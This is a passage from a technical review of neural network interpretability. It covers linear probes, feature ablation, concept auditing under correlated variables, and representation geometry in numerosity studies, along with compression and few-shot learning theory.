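A toy calculation shows how this is possible. Let the activity be $x = a\,s\,e_1 + b\,c\,e_2$, as in the earlier worked example without the interaction, with shape and colour independent. If $a=1$ and $b=4$, shape accounts for $1/17$ of the variance, or about 6%, and colour for 94%. The participation ratio over all inputs is $17^2/257 \approx 1.12$, so the layer looks almost one-dimensional. But if an output has weights $p$ on $e_1$ and $q$ on $e_2$, it computes

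$$z = a\,p\,s + b\,q\,c$$

and with $p=4$ and $q=1$ the two properties contribute equally. A large weight makes up for a small signal.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used the small signal. Moving the activity along the direction for either property reversed the network's answer about that property, and only extremely large changes affected its answer about the other. The hard property needed a smaller change, as we'd expect from its smaller signal. Yet a plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy property. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network's accuracy on the hard property fell to chance, and restoring it required at least four directions.

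Comparisons between networks can go wrong for the same reason. A common method compares the distances between inputs in two activity spaces. By this method, two networks that both computed hard properties could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The parallelism score avoids the size problem, but it doesn't account for the output weights.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy properties first. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A hard property can also take several forms in the activity. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard property first and also counted all the patterns of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

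The bias doesn't always favour the easier property. ResNets trained on images of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. One combination of training settings also produced a slight bias towards the harder property. So researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming that small signals are always the important ones. The follow-up *Representation biases* (2025) reports that others have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

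### Removing what a probe reads

Fang and colleagues removed partner-position units to test what an output depended on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They used a probe to find the directions that carry a property, removed those directions, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

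If removing part of a layer's activity changes the network's answers only slightly, the result is hard to interpret. When a layer codes shape in two places, removing one may leave the answers unchanged even though the network depends on shape. *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test" (ablation means removal). Fitting a new probe after the removal shows whether the property can still be read from what remains.

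A large change can mislead too if the probe has picked up something besides the property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore splits a language model's activity into many smaller features and sorts them by whether the probe, the model or both rely on them. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. The probe's weights didn't show which features the model used.

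Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the two kinds of dependence through the network. They approximated parts of two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with a sum of simpler features, only a few of them active at a time. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score for a concept such as toxicity, and which contributed to the model's choice of the next token (a word or part of one). Then they removed the features found in only one of the traces, or in both. The results for Gemma were:

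| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those that feed only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that feed only the output | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those that feed both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity result supports the sceptics. Removing the probe-only features didn't change a single next token, but it cut the score by 60%, so a monitor built on that probe would have registered a large change inside the model.

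Palit and colleagues go further and conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits, but the evidence for this is weaker. They chose the probe-only features because the trace to the next token didn't include them, so the selection itself partly explains their small effect on that token. The features common to both traces also matter a good deal, especially for truthfulness. In Llama, removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged at 0.11, so half of the claimed separation doesn't appear in that model.

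Testing only whether a concept affects the next token can also miss other uses of it. Palit and colleagues describe a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark and then continues neutrally, where the model might correctly predict the word "removed". The model's representation of toxicity may not affect that prediction but could still affect a later sentence or the answer to a direct question about the remark.

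### Auditing a network when the concepts are correlated

Sometimes a probe finds a concept that isn't separately present. Suppose a layer encodes only shape, and 95% of the squares in the test images are red and 95% of the circles are blue. A probe for colour can reach 95% accuracy by reading shape. An auditor using this probe would wrongly conclude that the network had learned a colour shortcut.

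*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent such false alarms by examining all the candidate concepts together. The method finds the weighted combination of concepts and the direction in the layer's activity that vary together most strongly, then subtracts both and looks for the next pair. Within each combination, it takes the concepts in order of weight and credits each one only with variation that the earlier ones don't explain. It also includes the correct answer as a candidate and reports how much variation remains unexplained.

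In the shape-only layer, colour has a correlation of 0.9 with shape, so on its own it appears to explain 81% of the variance. After accounting for shape, colour explains no additional variance, so the method correctly gives it zero.

To test this on skin-cancer images, Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope edge to a controlled share of the melanoma pictures and trained ten networks. As that share rose from 0 to 90%, the edge's importance at the output rose from about zero to 43%. They then compared the network trained without edges to one trained with edges in 40% of the melanomas. Both networks carried information about the edge in their early layers because the audit images showed it, but only the network trained with edges still carried much of that information at the output.

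The researchers also audited the clean network with image sets in which melanoma and the edge were increasingly linked. Their method assigned the edge less than 1% of the total in the last two layers for every set. An ordinary probe's score for the edge rose to as much as 12% of the total, although the network had been trained only on images without the edge.

Rane and colleagues applied their method to two medical networks for which the correct answer was unknown. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people by brain scan with 60.0% accuracy, and the method traced its output mainly to sex. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reduced accuracy to 53.3%, close to chance, though the smaller training set may explain some of the drop. The other network estimated age from brain scans. An ordinary probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age,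 but a statistical test found no dependence on it once age and the other concepts were taken into account. The test did find small dependences on three concepts, the same three that their method ranked highest after age.

The rule for shared variance reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a network's output is $z = s + 0.8c$, and shape and colour again have a correlation of 0.9. Shape comes first and receives 96% of the variance, which leaves colour with 4%, even though colour's weight is 80% of shape's. If the audit images combined shapes and colours evenly, colour would receive 39%. If they included only red squares and blue circles, shape and colour would be the same variable, and the method couldn't divide the credit meaningfully.

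Rane and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes linear codes, can't identify a concept that nobody supplied, and shows association rather than cause. They recommend following up its findings with targeted tests. At the final output, the method measures the network's answers rather than its internal geometry, and in their simulations a standard regression measure did slightly better there. The method had a clear advantage only in the internal layers, where it can show where a concept drops out.

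### Failure now or reuse later

The objection is decisive if an engineer wants to know whether a network will fail as it stands. The engineer can't tell this from a high parallelism score for shape or a large effective dimension, and needs a test that includes the output. For the last hidden layer, the engineer can multiply each coding direction by the output weights, as in the two-unit example, to see whether shape or colour changes the output more. This calculation assumes that the features' contributions add up. Kirichenko and colleagues found this to be approximately true on Waterbirds, where the network's output scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. For earlier layers, the engineer has to remove features or edit the activity directly.

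But people often keep a network's features and fit a new output layer, as in transfer learning. This discards the old output weights, and a concept that the original network ignored can be what the new task needs. A probe fitted to balanced examples shows whether the concept is available, and cross-condition generalisation shows whether examples from some conditions will be enough to find it. Kirichenko and colleagues' worst-group results are the strongest evidence that such unused features have practical value.

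Reusing learned features still has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture, using images with altered textures. Training only a new last layer on these images raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0% on pictures where shape and texture conflicted, while training the whole network raised it to 81.4%. The features learned from ordinary photographs therefore supported only part of the change.

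A new readout can also learn a shortcut. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the activity of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard property, using labels that the two properties predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied strongly on the easy one. An engineer who reuses a network with a clean shape direction therefore still needs blue squares and red circles in the training data for the new output layer.

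## Single units or their arrangement: the test with number and proportion

Cho and colleagues counted selective units, measured the geometry of activity and fitted probes in the same networks, so the three kinds of evidence can be compared directly. They studied two properties of dot pictures, the number of dots and the proportion that are white. The results show whether ordinary visual training makes these easily confused properties easier to tell apart. They can't show which rule a network uses for its own answers, because none of the networks had learned to report either property. The study is a recent preprint, which other groups have had little time to check.

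### Pictures in which count and proportion disagree

Each picture contains $W$ white and $B$ black dots. The number of dots, $N=W+B$, ranges from 1 to 30, and the proportion that are white is $P=W/N$. The 18,000 pictures cover all 495 combinations of $W$ and $B$. They come in three versions, of which one controls dot size, one controls total dot area and one controls the extent of the group.

In the main test, a linear probe receives a network's activity for two pictures and has to pick the one with the higher proportion of white dots. If one picture has 4 white dots out of 6 and the other has 6 out of 12, the first has the higher proportion (67% against 50%) but fewer white dots, so a probe that relied on the number of white dots would choose wrongly. In a conflict trial like this, the picture with the higher proportion must also have fewer dots in total. The total is $N=W/P$, where $W$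 is the number of white dots and $P$ is their proportion, so a smaller $W$ and a larger $P$ give a smaller $N$. Cho and colleagues also use a broader definition, which requires only that the picture with the higher proportion have fewer dots in total, as with 6 white dots out of 9 and 5 out of 10.

The idea comes from research on children. In *Winning or losing*, Hamamouche and Cordes (2023) showed children pairs of spinners divided into red and blue pieces, where the better choice was the spinner with the larger share of red. When the better spinner had fewer red pieces, children aged three to five chose correctly 52% of the time and children aged six to nine 64% of the time. Accuracy rose more, from 60% to 82%, when count and proportion agreed. The older children were better at judging proportion but no less distracted by the count. A network's score on trials where count and proportion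 conflict could rise for the same reason, so we need to compare it with the score on trials where they agree.

### Similar units, different scores

Cho and colleagues compared untrained copies of AlexNet, an older image network, with copies pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The table shows averages over 20 networks of each kind, except for the first comparison task, where the source doesn't give the number of networks.

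| Measure | Untrained | Pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Which picture has more dots? (selective units only) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Which has the higher proportion? (whole layer, ordinary pairs) | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| The same, close proportions, white count agrees | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| The same, close proportions, white count conflicts | 49.9% | 60.6% |

The untrained networks had a slightly larger share of selective units than the pretrained ones. Pretraining sharpened the units' tuning, raising a selectivity index from 0.569 to 0.948, but the share of selective units did not indicate how the networks differed on conflict trials.

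But this isn't a fair test of the view that selective units reveal a concept. The researchers identified the units using dots of a single colour, so the proportion of white never varied, and a unit could be selected even if it also responded strongly to proportion. A fairer test would count only units that respond to number and not to proportion in two-coloured pictures. *Multiple Numerical Representations Within Single Units of Deep Neural Networks* (Cho, 2026) partly addresses this. In an untrained AlexNet, 2.82% of the number-selective units also responded to proportion, about twice as many as expected by chance. The abstract gives no comparable figure for a trained network.

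*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, by Brandes, Groot and Alhama, gives better evidence against counting number-selective units. It used rendered pictures of everyday objects, with 1,000 test pictures for each of 16 numbers, which avoids the small samples that Zhang and Wu criticised. Networks trained on number alone, or on number and object type together, averaged 0.57 and 0.59 respectively across familiar objects, altered sizes and unfamiliar objects, where 1 is perfect. They did worst on unfamiliar objects, but still generalised to them usefully. Only 0.05% and 0.19% of the units in their last layers were number-selective. A network trained only on object type had a higher share, 0.39%, than either of them, yet probes decoded number poorly from it.

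### Reading the conflict scores

The probe on the untrained AlexNet probably used some information about proportion but also relied on the white count, which helped when the two agreed and hurt when they conflicted. This would explain why it scored 76.9% on agreeing trials but 49.9% on conflicting ones. A probe with no information would have scored about 50% on both. The test contained 640 agreeing pairs and 160 conflicting ones. If the training pairs had the same mix, counting white dots would have worked 80% of the time, so training would have favored this shortcut.

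Pretraining narrowed AlexNet's gap between agreeing and conflicting trials only modestly, from 27 points to 18, but AlexNet was the weakest of the 12 pretrained architectures on conflict trials. All 12 improved with pretraining, to a median of about 81%, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, reached 95.0%. For ten of the architectures, the researchers tested only one network with pretraining and one without, so small differences between architectures mean little.

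The untrained AlexNet failed only when total number and proportion conflicted and the proportions were also close. It scored 90.0% on ordinary pairs, and total number and proportion conflicted in half of those, so it must have been right on at least about 80% of the conflicting pairs. Pretraining seems to have helped with fine distinctions in general. With it, the probe's accuracy at picking which of two pictures had one more dot rose by 13.9 points on agreeing trials and 9.7 on conflicting ones.

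### The angle between two properties

To find how the activity changes with number, Cho and colleagues averaged the activity for each number across all proportions. They then applied principal component analysis to these averages, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They did the same for proportion. The directions they kept for each property span its subspace. In AlexNet, the subspace was a line for number and a plane for proportion. In the other architectures, it was a plane for both properties.

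The angle $\theta$ between the subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other:

$$\cos\theta = \sigma_{\max}(V_N^{\top}V_P)$$

The columns of $V_N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the number subspace, the columns of $V_P$ do the same for the proportion subspace, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the two matrices' product. In AlexNet, $\cos\theta$ is the length of the number direction's projection onto the proportion plane. For example, if the number direction is $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ and the plane contains the first two axes, the projection has length 0.8 and the angle is about 37°.

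This angle can reveal a problem that the parallelism score does not. The shape and colour steps are 90° apart in the original two-unit layer, but only 18° apart in the variant where red adds 4 to both units. In that variant, a probe fitted to red inputs failed on blue ones even though the parallelism score was perfect.

Conversely, the shape and colour subspaces can be at 90° even when shape doesn't transfer between colours at all. This happens in the earlier worked example with an interaction, because averaging over colours removes the interaction. An engineer would therefore need both measures to tell whether a property transfers.

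### The overlap between response clouds

The angle ignores how widely responses scatter around each average. Cho and colleagues therefore fitted a Gaussian cloud to the responses for each of the 495 conditions, within the space spanned by both subspaces. For each pair of clouds they calculated the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical clouds. If two clouds have the same shape and their centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, it is

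$$BC = e^{-d^2/8}$$

or 0.61 at two standard deviations and 0.14 at four. The reported overlap is the average over all pairs. Most pairs are far apart, so even a low average allows neighbouring conditions to overlap heavily. In the pretrained AlexNet, a probe named the exact number of dots only 29.2% of the time.

Pretraining widened AlexNet's angle from 5.8° to 31.6° and cut its overlap from 0.282 to 0.083. Both measures changed in the same direction in all 12 architectures, though by very different amounts. In PoolFormer the angle grew from 1.7° to 39.8°, while in UniCL, a network trained on images and text, it grew only from 18.1° to 18.8°. No pretrained architecture reached 40°, so the separation was only partial. At 31.6°, about 73% of the variance along AlexNet's number direction still lies in the proportion plane, compared with 99% before pretraining.

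The angle also does not reliably predict which pretrained architecture will do best on conflict trials. Across the 12 architectures, the correlation between angle and accuracy is about −0.05 when white count and proportion conflict, based on the published figures. For overlap, the correlation is about −0.2, or −0.5 without AlexNet, whose activity came from an earlier kind of layer. Twelve networks are too few for precise estimates. Cho and colleagues plot correlations that combine trained and untrained networks, but training could improve both geometry and accuracy without one causing the other.

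### Editing the activity directly

To test cause more directly, Cho and colleagues edited the activity of the 12 pretrained networks and left the images and weights unchanged. They changed the overlap by moving each response $x$ towards or away from the average for its condition, $\mu_c$:

$$x' = x + (a-1)\,QQ^{\top}(x-\mu_c)$$

Here $Q$ contains perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces combined. Within that space, $a=0.25$ shrinks each cloud to a quarter of its width, and $a=4$ makes it four times as wide. The averages don't move, so the angle stays the same. To change the angle, the researchers applied a smooth deformation that shifted it by up to 15° either way and kept the overlap nearly constant.

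After each edit, they fitted new probes for number and proportion and measured the probes' accuracy. They then kept each probe fixed, removed all variation along the other property's subspace, and recorded how much the probe's error grew, which they call "damage". A number probe with high damage depends on directions that also carry proportion.

Widening the angle reduced damage and narrowing it increased damage, but accuracy hardly changed. More overlap lowered accuracy and increased damage. Probes on two layers can therefore be equally accurate but depend to different degrees on the other property's directions. This matters to anyone who wants to remove or alter one property without affecting the other.

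Much of this result follows from the definitions, though. Removing AlexNet's proportion plane leaves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the number signal's length, which is 52% at 31.6°. Narrowing the angle by 15° would leave 29%, and widening it by 15° would leave 73%. Overlap measures how easily conditions can be confused, so holding it constant should also keep the accuracy of a newly fitted probe roughly constant. The edits confirm that the two measures behave as intended, but they don't show that a wider angle improved the conflict scores, because the researchers didn't run conflict trials on the edited activity.

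Pretraining had a less consistent effect on damage. Damage is meaningful only if a probe does better than always guessing the middle value. For number, probes did so both before and after pretraining in only five architectures, and damage fell in four of them. For proportion, probes did so in ten architectures, and damage fell in only four. In AlexNet, damage fell from 3.22 steps to 1.97 for number and rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.34, for proportion.

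### Other kinds of training

Cho and colleagues also trained AlexNet without correct labels or without photographs. In self-supervised learning, a network trains without category labels. One method, SimCLR, teaches it to match two altered versions of the same image, and another, RotNet, teaches it to tell how far an image has been rotated. The networks trained on synthetic images all used SimCLR. The last two columns of the table give accuracy at comparing close proportions when the white count agrees with the proportions and when it conflicts with them.

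| Training | Angle | Overlap | Agrees | Conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 76.9% | 49.9% |
| Photographs, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| Photographs, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| Photographs that sharpen over time, correct labels | 51.9° | 0.084 | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| Photographs, SimCLR | 46.8° | 0.065 | 82.8% | 61.6% |
| Photographs, RotNet | 32.6° | 0.102 | 74.8% | 52.6% |
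| Random noise | 1.6° | 0.561 | 52.3% | 72.5% |
| Striped gratings | 35.5° | 0.211 | 70.5% | 65.9% |
| Images with natural-looking statistics | 39.9° | 0.062 | 84.4% | 65.9% |
| Computer-generated patterns (Shaders) | 58.3° | 0.052 | 82.9% | 59.6% |

Neither category labels nor photographs were needed for the properties to separate. Training on generated patterns produced the widest angle and lowest overlap of all. Training on shuffled labels left the properties less separated than in an untrained network, so the training data must contain some regularity for the network to learn, and weight changes alone don't produce the separation.

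The conflict scores track the geometry much less closely. The noise-trained network has nearly the worst geometry but the highest conflict score, 72.5%. Cho and colleagues say the source of this exception is unclear. They point out that the network's accuracy was only 52.3% on agreeing trials and 56.4% overall, and that probes of its activity did no better than a constant guess, although the appendix shows them slightly ahead for proportion.

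The probe may have been biased towards pictures with fewer dots. On these conflict trials, the picture with the higher proportion always has fewer dots, so a probe that always chose the picture with fewer dots would score 100% without any information about proportion. A weaker bias could produce the observed pattern. The shuffled-label network may have had a milder form of the same bias, since it too did better on conflicting trials than on agreeing ones and almost matched the ordinary pretrained network's 60.6%.

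Across the ten kinds of training in the table, the correlation between overlap and conflict accuracy is about +0.3, whereas the theory predicts a negative correlation. Most of this positive correlation comes from the noise-trained network. The results fit the theory better when probes compare the number of dots and proportion is the distraction. In that case the correlation is about −0.8, so networks with less overlap usually had higher conflict accuracy.

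### Transfer to new ranges

Cross-condition generalisation is a more direct test of a transferable concept. Cho and colleagues fitted a probe to compare number in pictures with mostly black dots, tested it on pictures with mostly white dots, and then swapped the two sets. Pretraining improved this transfer in 11 of the 12 architectures, including AlexNet, where it rose from 85.8% to 92.0%. They also fitted probes to compare proportion in pictures with up to 15 dots and tested them on pictures with 16 to 30, and vice versa. For proportion, pretraining improved transfer in only six architectures and worsened it in the other six.

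The clearest counterexample is the gMLP architecture. Before training, its angle was only 0.7°, yet its probes transferred with 93.2% accuracy for number and 91.7% for proportion. Pretraining widened the angle to 33.3° and reduced the overlap, but transfer fell to 90.9% and 81.0%. A wide angle between two properties is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a comparison to carry over.

Another control comes closer to testing for a shortcut. A higher proportion of white dots often means a higher proportion of white area, so a probe could rely on area instead of the number of dots. The researchers fitted a proportion probe to the original pictures, then tested it without refitting on pictures with the area cue reversed. Probes for pretrained networks remained more accurate than probes for untrained ones, so the advantage of pretraining can't come from white area alone.

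Dots are very simple pictures. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* reports that, with photorealistic scenes, probes could read number across different objects and backgrounds from networks trained on object recognition. The probes could not do this with untrained networks, which seemed to encode simple visual statistics of the scene instead. Untrained AlexNet's 84.5% score on dots may therefore be weak evidence that it encodes number as such.

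The probes' small training sets could also explain some of the low conflict scores. A comparison probe for AlexNet receives 43,264 activations for each picture but learns from only 800 pairs. When Cho and colleagues instead fitted a probe to 14,400 single pictures, it placed the proportion in the correct one of seven bins 69.2% of the time even in the untrained network, compared with 14% for guessing. The untrained layer may therefore contain a good deal of information about proportion that a probe can't learn to extract from 800 pairs. Repeating the conflict trials with many more training pairs would show how much of the gain from pretraining comes from new information and how much comes from making existing information easier to extract.

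## Whether compression signals a concept or a shortcut

Researchers disagree about whether compression is a good sign. When Cho and colleagues widened the response clouds for number and proportion, both properties became harder to read, which suggests that tight clouds are desirable. Chou and colleagues, however, treat overly compressed class manifolds as a warning of poor transfer. Some other researchers found that the networks with the most compressed activity generalised best, while others found that compression went with poor results on new classes. They disagree partly because they use "compression" for several different measurements.

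### Measuring compression

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that describe their positions without much loss. For points on a circle it is one, because an angle is enough. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from distances. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points fill $d$ dimensions evenly at that scale, this ratio $\mu$ has the density

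$$f(\mu \mid d) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

and half the ratios exceed $2^{1/d}$. That is 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions, where the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The estimate is the value of $d$ that best fits the observed ratios.

The participation ratio, one of the markers that Chou and colleagues tested, uses the variances along straight axes, so a bend counts as an extra dimension. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it has equal variance along two axes, so its participation ratio is $(1+1)^2/(1+1)=2$. The gap between a curved shape's intrinsic dimension and the number of straight axes it spans can be much larger in real networks. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but they needed about 200 straight axes to cover 90% of the variance. The number of straight axes followed much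 the same pattern across layers in trained and untrained networks, but the intrinsic dimension did not.

One dominant property can distort both measures. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data (2023)* points out that stretching the points along one coordinate can reduce the measured intrinsic dimension to one, although the points still vary in as many ways as before. Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect by adding a random brightness to each image in a set of handwritten digits. The measured dimension of the images fell from about 13 to about 3, but a network trained on the altered images still reached about 98% accuracy. A prominent shortcut cue could lower the measured dimension in the same way.

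In complete neural collapse, all the examples of a class converge on one point in the last hidden layer. If ten classes collapse onto ten equally spaced points, there is no variation within any class, but the participation ratio of all the points together is 9. The same layer can therefore look fully compressed or quite high-dimensional, depending on whether we measure one class or all of them.

### Evidence for compressed activity

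Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer in 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using about 2,000 training images drawn from all the categories. The dimension ranged from about 25 in AlexNet to about 12 in ResNet-152, and networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on test images. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94, and 0.99 among the five ResNets. They also trained a small network on digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Its dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network, whereas it fell with correct labels.

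The correlation between dimension and accuracy is strong, but the test images came from the same source as the training images, so a network could have done well by using shortcuts. The networks also differed in depth and design, which could affect both.

The result also doesn't show much about variation within classes, because 2,000 images from about 1,000 categories is only about two per category. If those two lie close together and all the other images are far away, $\mu$ is large and the estimated dimension is low. The low values in accurate networks may partly reflect well-clustered classes. That probably doesn't explain them fully, since the estimate for VGG-16 stayed stable when the researchers changed the number of images.

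According to Chou and colleagues, Galanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural collapse can carry over to new images and even new classes if the network has trained on enough classes with many examples of each. This would make new classes easy to learn, because a few labelled examples would be enough to locate the rest of the class.

### What large learning rates compress

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tests how the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights, affects reliance on shortcuts. The researchers trained networks on images in which an easy cue usually went with the label, such as digits whose colour mostly matched their value, then tested them on images where the cue was uninformative. Higher learning rates gave higher test accuracy, up to the point where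 training broke down. On the coloured digits, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst models was about 4 percentage points for a simple fully connected network and 31 for a ResNet-50.

The networks also became more compressible in two senses. The researchers could remove more of the units or filters and keep more of the test accuracy. And a small part of each input's activity vector came closer to describing the whole. If $x$ is that vector and $x_{\text{top}}$ keeps only its largest tenth of values, with zeros elsewhere, the score is

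$$1-\frac{\lVert x-x_{\text{top}}\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

For ten units, it is about 0.71 when one has an activation of 10 and the other nine have activations of 1, and about 0.05 when all ten activations are equal.

This study scores the compressibility of individual activation vectors, so neither result is about the dimension of a class manifold. Vectors can score high even when they vary a great deal within a class. Suppose each square activates just one of ten units, and each unit is active equally often. Every vector then has a perfect score of 1, but together the vectors have a participation ratio of 9. If instead each square activates all ten units equally, at a strength that depends on its size, the score is only 0.05, but the vectors lie on a line.

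A third measurement comes closer to neural collapse. Class separation also rose with the learning rate, where

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

compares the average difference between images of the same class with the average over all images. Classes became tighter relative to the overall spread, and robustness to shortcuts improved at the same time. The study didn't test whether these features also worked for new classes.

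The proposed mechanism doesn't depend on compression. The networks learn the easy cue first and therefore misclassify the exceptions. Large learning rates make the output scores grow quickly, so these mistakes become very confident. The usual training loss for one image is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the right answer. Suppose 2.5% of the images in a two-class task are exceptions and the network relies entirely on the cue. If it gives every answer it chooses a probability of 90%, the exceptions supply about 36% of the total loss. At 99%, they supply about 92%, so training mostly works to correct them. Across the experiments, the largest share of the loss that exceptions reached during training correlated strongly with accuracy on the balanced test.

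This explanation depends on exceptions, so a large learning rate would have no such advantage if every square were red. The researchers also found that accuracy began to improve at learning rates too low to make the activations sparser. They conclude that sparser activations are a side effect of large learning rates, not the cause of the robustness.

### Evidence for varied activity

Masarczyk and colleagues in 2023 and Harun and colleagues in 2024 studied the "tunnel effect" by examining how a network's activity for new classes changes from layer to layer. According to Chou and colleagues' summary, where a linear probe's accuracy on the new classes dropped from one layer to later ones, the numerical rank of the activity those classes produced dropped too. For example, if a layer that encodes outline, size and texture fed into one that encodes only outline, a probe on the later layer could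 no longer separate new classes that differ only in texture. In 2025, Harun and colleagues also studied, layer by layer, how neural collapse relates to performance on new classes.

According to Chou and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) encouraged a network's features to be diverse and uncorrelated, which improved performance under changed conditions in both image and video classification. An intervention is better evidence than a correlation between rank and transfer across layers, because a drop in rank could accompany some other change that harms transfer. But a training method that makes features more diverse may have other effects too, so the result doesn't establish that higher dimension caused the improvement.

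### Learning a new class from a few examples

Theory offers a reason why variety within a class might help. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, report that Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) concluded that learning from few examples works better when the activity for each object class has a higher dimension. The effect of dimension on the error shrinks in proportion to the number of examples.

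A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Take two new classes whose centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart. Each class has a total variance of $R^2$, spread evenly over the same $D$ directions, all perpendicular to the line between the centres. A classifier averages $m$ examples of each class and assigns a new image to the nearer average. Its error is roughly

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2R^2}\,m\sqrt{\frac{D}{2m+1}}\right)$$

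With one example per class and $\Delta=R$, the error is about 16% for $D=12$ and 2% for $D=48$. One example isn't enough to separate the features of the class from the peculiarities of that example, but a new image is less likely to share those peculiarities by chance in a space with more dimensions. With ten examples per class, the peculiarities mostly average out and the error is well below 1% for both values of $D$.

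A higher dimension can reduce errors in this calculation even though it makes classes harder to separate in the formula for the critical number of units, because the two measure different things. The formula gives the smallest number of random mixtures of units that still allows a boundary between the entire clouds. This calculation gives the error rate of a classifier that uses every unit and has seen a few examples.

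### When the best code expands

Wakhloo and colleagues derived a formula for a broader problem. Each input has several underlying properties, or latent variables, such as the size and position of an object. As in Johnston and Fusi's experiments, each task is a yes-or-no question set by a randomly placed flat boundary. A linear readout learns each task from $p$ labelled examples by averaging the activity, much as the classifier above does. Its error, averaged over tasks, is

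$$E_g=\frac{1}{\pi}\tan^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2p\,c^2\,\mathrm{PR}}+\frac1f+\frac1s-1}$$

Here $\mathrm{PR}$ is the participation ratio of all the activity, and $c$ measures how strongly single units covary with the latent variables. The term $f$ is highest when independent variables have uncorrelated coding directions with equal variance, and $s$ is highest when noise lies outside those directions. Raising any of the four while holding the others fixed lowers the error. As $p$ grows, the term with $c$ and $\mathrm{PR}$ shrinks toward zero, and the error comes to depend only on $f$ and $s$.

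In practice the four quantities can't vary freely. For the best possible code, Wakhloo and colleagues found that the variance given to variable $i$ is

$$\psi_i = C\,\frac{\omega_i}{2p\,\omega_i+\pi\sum_k\omega_k}$$

where $\omega_i$ is the variance of the latent variable itself and $C$ sets the overall scale. In their model, variables with more variance matter more to the average task.

Suppose there are 20 independent variables and no noise, so $1/s=0$. Ten of the variables are strong, with variance 9, and ten are weak, with variance 1. The table compares two fixed codes. The compressed code gives each weak variable 16% as much variance as a strong one, which is the best choice for ten examples. The even code gives all 20 variables the same variance.

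| Labelled examples | Best weak-to-strong ratio | Participation ratio of best code | Error, compressed code | Error, even code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.16 | 13.2 | 30.4% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 19.9 | 9.5% | 5.6% |

For the even code, $c=0.05$, $\mathrm{PR}=20$ and $f=1$. With ten examples, the expression under the root is $\pi/(2\times10\times0.05^2\times20)+1-1=\pi$, which gives the 33.6%. The compressed code has a lower participation ratio, 13.2, but its $c$ is higher, about 0.079, and the increase in $c^2$ outweighs the drop in $\mathrm{PR}$. With 1,000 examples, this advantage hardly matters, and the compressed code does worse because its $f$ is only 0.93, which more examples can't make up for.

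So a higher dimension can accompany either better or worse learning from few examples. Sorscher and colleagues considered variation within object classes, while the participation ratio here covers all variation in the activity, including variation related to the properties the tasks are about.

In tests on artificial networks, the formula predicted errors well. For a network that locates parts of a mouse's body in photographs, the formula's predictions were slightly biased but accounted for about 99% of the variation in error between layers. Dimension rose from layer to layer as the error fell. In a smaller trained network, however, each ReLU step sharply raised the dimension and lowered $c$ but barely changed the error, so dimension alone would have been a poor guide to performance there.

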